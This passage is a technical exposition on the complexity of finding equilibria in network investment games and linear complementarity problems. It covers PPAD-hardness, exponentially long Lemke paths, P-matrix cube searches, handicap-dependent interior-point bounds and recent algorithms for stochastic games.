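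### Network games are PPAD-complete

Finding an equilibrium of a capped investment game is also PPAD-complete. The problem is in PPAD because its best-response map uses only addition, multiplication by constants, maxima and minima. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an exact fixed point of such a map is equivalent to PPAD.

For the other direction, take any map of this type from the cube [0,1]^k to itself, and write its computation as a sequence of steps. Since max(a,c) = a + max(0, c − a), every step can take the form max(0, ℓ), where ℓ is a linear expression in earlier values. This is the best response of an investor with target ℓ, so we can add one player per step. Each coordinate of the cube also becomes a player, with a cap of 1 and the corresponding output of the map as its target. If a player's target would include its own investment, another player can copy that investment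 and the target can use the copy. If the other players' caps are high enough, the equilibria of this game are exactly the fixed points of the map.

Free-riding games are no easier to solve than capped games in general, because any capped game can be turned into one with only substitutes, the type of game for which Lemke's method is always guaranteed to converge. Suppose that player j encourages player i with weight g. We can replace this link with an intermediary that has a stand-alone investment of K ≥ g u_j and that j discourages with weight g. The intermediary then invests K − g x_j. If it discourages i with weight 1 and we raise b_i by K, player i's target stays the same. The construction needs one-way links. Papadimitriou and Peng proved the corresponding result for public-goods games on directed networks.

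When influence is mutual, the equilibria are the points that satisfy the first-order conditions for maximising b'x − x'Gx/2 over the box. Finding such a point is a problem in CLS, a class inside PPAD that is believed to be smaller. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Zheng, 2026) describes CLS as capturing the difficulty of exactly this type of problem.

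Accepting approximate answers doesn't always make the problem easy. Anagnostides and Zheng study a weaker solution concept that every Nash equilibrium satisfies. For some fixed error, finding even an approximate solution of this kind is PPAD-hard in polymatrix games where no player has more than three neighbours. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in these games is therefore also PPAD-hard for some fixed error.

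### Exponentially long paths

A network game with a very simple structure can force Lemke's method through 2^n pivots. Number the players from 1 to n and let each player discourage all later players with weight 2, with no influence in the other direction and no caps. Choose b_i = 2^n − 2^(n−i). With three players, b = (4, 6, 7), and with d = (1,1,1) the path is

| z0 | x1 | x2 | x3 | What happens |
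|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Player 3 starts |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Player 2 starts |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Player 3 stops |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Player 1 starts |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Player 3 starts again |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Player 2 stops |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Player 3 stops |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | The method ends |

Including the first swap, this takes eight pivots. Each additional player doubles the number, so with 50 players the method would need more than a thousand trillion. As the tax falls by 1, a player's target rises by 1 if an even number of earlier players are investing and falls by 1 if an odd number are. The last player's target therefore changes direction whenever an earlier player starts or stops investing, and the values of b_i make it cross zero between any two of these events.

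But the equilibrium is obvious, since player 1 ignores everyone else and invests 2^(n−1), which is enough to keep all the others at zero. Lemke's method also finds it in only two pivots for any n if player 1's weight in the covering vector is 0.5 instead of 1, because player 1 then starts investing first and the others never invest.

Murty published the first exponential examples of this kind in 1978. A year later, Fathi showed that the number of pivots can grow exponentially even when M is symmetric and positive definite. Such an LCP is equivalent to minimising a convex quadratic function, which other methods can do in polynomial time.

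These examples leave open whether a better starting point always exists. In 1994 Morris constructed LCPs for which the path is exponentially long from every standard starting point, where each starting point corresponds to a choice of the pair whose members may both be positive. Savani and von Stengel did the same for the Lemke–Howson method on two-player games in 2006. McLennan and Tourky show in *Imitation Games and Computation* (2008) that the two results are closely related. If player 1's payoff matrix comes from one of Morris's problems, and player 2 gets a positive payoff only for choosing the same strategy as player 1, the Lemke–Howson paths of the game trace out the paths of the original problem. Morris's examples therefore directly give games with exponentially long Lemke–Howson paths.

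A pivoting method for linear programs can choose its edges freely, and researchers long hoped that a clever rule would always find a short path. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the shortest path along a polytope's edges between two vertices can grow faster than any polynomial. Huiberts concludes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that no simplex method that visits only exact vertices can run in polynomial time. But the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Practical codes also perturb the bounds slightly, and a simplex method that does this runs in polynomial time.

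### Typical path lengths

In 1986, Megiddo studied the average case for LCPs with m rows in which the columns of M and the vector q point in uniformly random directions. The count includes all complementary vertices with z0 > 0, even those on paths that the method never visits. With d = (1,…,1), their average number grows roughly like 1.15^m, which is about 1.3 million for m = 100. With d = (ε, ε², …, ε^m) and ε close to zero, the average is m²/8 + 3m/8, or about 1,290 for m = 100.

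The difference arises because y = q + Mz + d z0, so a positive d makes the basic y variables more likely to be positive. With equal weights, this applies to all of them at once, and exponentially many more bases become feasible. With steeply decreasing weights, z0 has a large effect only on the few rows before the first row whose y variable is nonbasic.

Random matrices are a poor model of most games, because each player has few neighbours and the matrix entries follow a pattern. When von Stengel and colleagues tested the sequence form on game trees, the number of pivots stayed close to the number of variables. The best way to estimate the number of pivots for a given type of network game is to run the method on instances of increasing size and count them.

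### Games with a P-matrix

If G is a P-matrix, the equilibrium is unique, and the PPAD-hardness proof above doesn't apply, because the games it constructs can have several equilibria. As of late 2026, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for LCPs with P-matrices, but nobody expects these problems to be NP-hard, because Megiddo proved in 1988 that their NP-hardness would imply NP = coNP.

One approach is to search on a cube. Without caps, each of the 2^n patterns of investors is a corner of an n-dimensional cube, and each edge adds or removes one investor. Solving the linear equations for a pattern gives the directions of the edges at its corner. A player's edge points away from the corner if the player is an investor whose computed amount is negative, or a non-investor who would gain by investing. When G is a P-matrix, every face of the cube has exactly one sink, and the sink of the whole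 cube is the equilibrium.

Hansen and Zwick report in *An improved randomized algorithm for finding sinks of Acyclic Unique Sink Orientations* (2026) that the best algorithm for finding the sink of a general cube of this type is randomised and takes about 1.438^n steps. For 50 players this is roughly 77 million steps, up to a constant factor, compared with more than a thousand trillion patterns. If the cube has no directed cycles, their own algorithm needs only about e^√(2n) steps, or about 22,000 for 50 players.

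The cubes of P-matrix games can contain cycles, however. In the three-player ring on which Lemke's method cycled, for example, directed edges lead from the pattern {1} through {1,2}, {2}, {2,3}, {3} and {1,3} back to {1}. The sink is {1,2,3}.

### Interior-point methods and the handicap number

Interior-point methods move through the interior of the feasible region instead of between its corners. They replace the complementarity condition with z_i y_i = μ for every i, where μ > 0, and follow the solution as μ shrinks to zero. Each step uses Newton's method and solves one system of linear equations. When M is positive semidefinite, the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

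For other matrices, the bound depends on how far M is from being positive semidefinite. If M is positive semidefinite, the products x_i(Mx)_i have a nonnegative sum for every real vector x. The handicap number κ is the smallest κ ≥ 0 for which multiplying all the positive products by 1 + 4κ makes this sum nonnegative for every x.

For the leader and the eager follower, with G_21 = −3 and G_12 = 0, the products are x_1² and x_2² − 3x_1x_2. The worst case is x = (1, 1.5), where they are 1 and −2.25, so 1 + 4κ = 2.25 and the handicap κ is 5/16. In Game A, x = (1, −1) makes both products −1, so the handicap is infinite because there is no positive product for 1 + 4κ to multiply. The handicap is finite for every P-matrix and every positive semidefinite matrix, but not for every copositive matrix.

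Caps don't change the handicap. In the LCP of a capped game, a vector (x,λ) has two products for player i, x_i(Gx)_i + x_iλ_i and −x_iλ_i, which sum to x_i(Gx)_i. The multipliers λ can therefore only increase the sizes of the positive and negative totals by the same amount. This brings the ratio of their sizes closer to 1, so the worst case has λ = 0.

In 1991, Kojima, Megiddo, Noma and Yoshise gave an interior-point method whose running time is proportional to 1 + κ. All later bounds depended on κ in the same way until 2026, when *Newton Steps are Faster for Linear Complementarity Problems* reduced the dependence to a square root. For n variables, the number of steps is proportional to the smaller of

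√n (1 + κ) and n^(9/8) √(1 + κ),

times roughly the number of digits in the input. With n = 100 and κ = 1,000,000, the first is about 10 million and the second about 178,000. The steps themselves are ordinary Newton steps. The improvement comes from measuring their progress with weights that change along the way, and an implementation never has to compute these weights.

The square root doesn't yield a polynomial algorithm for P-matrices, because the handicap can be exponentially large. Suppose that n players form a hierarchy in which each encourages all later players with weight 1. Let x = (1, 1, 2, 4, …), where each entry after the first is the sum of all earlier ones, except that the last entry is half that sum. The first product is 1, the last is −2^(2n−6), and the rest are zero, so κ is at least 2^(2n−8) − 1/4, or about 5 × 10^27 for 50 players.

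A change of units solves this problem. If we measure each player's investment in units twice as large as the previous player's and rescale the rows to match, the influences become −1/2, −1/4 and so on, and the matrix becomes positive semidefinite. In *Handicap reduction for linear complementarity problems*, E.-Nagy and Végh (2026) define the optimised handicap as the smallest handicap that such a rescaling can achieve. It is zero for every triangular matrix with a positive diagonal, including the game on which Lemke's method took 2^n pivots. They give an algorithm whose running time depends on the optimised handicap and which does not require the best units in advance.

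But rescaling doesn't always help. E.-Nagy and Végh give an example that corresponds to three players in a ring, each discouraged by one neighbour with weight a ≥ 3 and encouraged by the other with weight 1. Its handicap is at least (a − 3)/8 in any units, which exceeds 10^28 when a has thirty digits. They also prove that the handicap κ of a rational matrix is at most exponential in the length of the input, so log(1 + κ) is at most polynomial in that length. An interior-point method with running time polynomial in the input length and log(1 + κ) would therefore solve all P-matrix problems in polynomial time.

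### What algorithms for stochastic games imply

P-matrix problems are closely connected to stochastic games. In these games, a token moves along the edges of a graph, and at each vertex either one of the two players or chance chooses the next edge. Each edge has a reward, and one player tries to maximise the long-run reward while the other tries to minimise it. Condon's simple stochastic games, in which one player tries to reach a target vertex, belong to this family. No polynomial-time algorithm for these games was known for decades.

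In October 2026, OpenAI found a quasipolynomial algorithm for games of this kind that runs in time 2^(O((log L)²)) for an input of length L. This is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential time. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) independently gives a quasipolynomial algorithm by a more general method. By late November there was also a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games in which the players take turns, and Kalai lists this result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026).

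These algorithms do not solve the P-matrix problem. One can write a stochastic game as an LCP with a P-matrix, but nobody knows how to write every such LCP as a stochastic game, so a fast algorithm for stochastic games covers only the P-matrices that come from those games. For the same reason, the algorithms don't help with games such as Game A, which have several equilibria.

The method of Soleymani and Farina applies to more than stochastic games. It approximates a fixed point of any map from a cube to itself that never increases the largest coordinate difference between two points. The best-response map of a capped game has this property if, possibly after a change of units, the absolute influences on each player add up to at most 1. But if the sums are below 1, a rescaling makes G positive definite, and interior-point methods already solve the game in polynomial time. The method does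 not cover the ring of three players with influences of 2, where best responses double differences. No change of units can fix this, because each player's unit would have to be at least twice as large as the next one's all the way round the ring.

If future rewards in a stochastic game shrink by a factor γ per step, the handicap of the resulting matrix is at most proportional to n/(1 − γ)². The old interior-point bound therefore grew with 1/(1 − γ)², while the new one grows with 1/(1 − γ), like the bounds for specialised algorithms that repeatedly improve a player's strategy. None of these bounds is useful when γ is extremely close to 1. For games in which chance controls only a fixed number of vertices, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives an algorithm whose number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the size of the graph and doesn't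 depend on γ, the rewards or the probabilities. Its core is a method for games without chance that updates both players' strategies at once in each round, at least halving the gap between what the two strategies guarantee.
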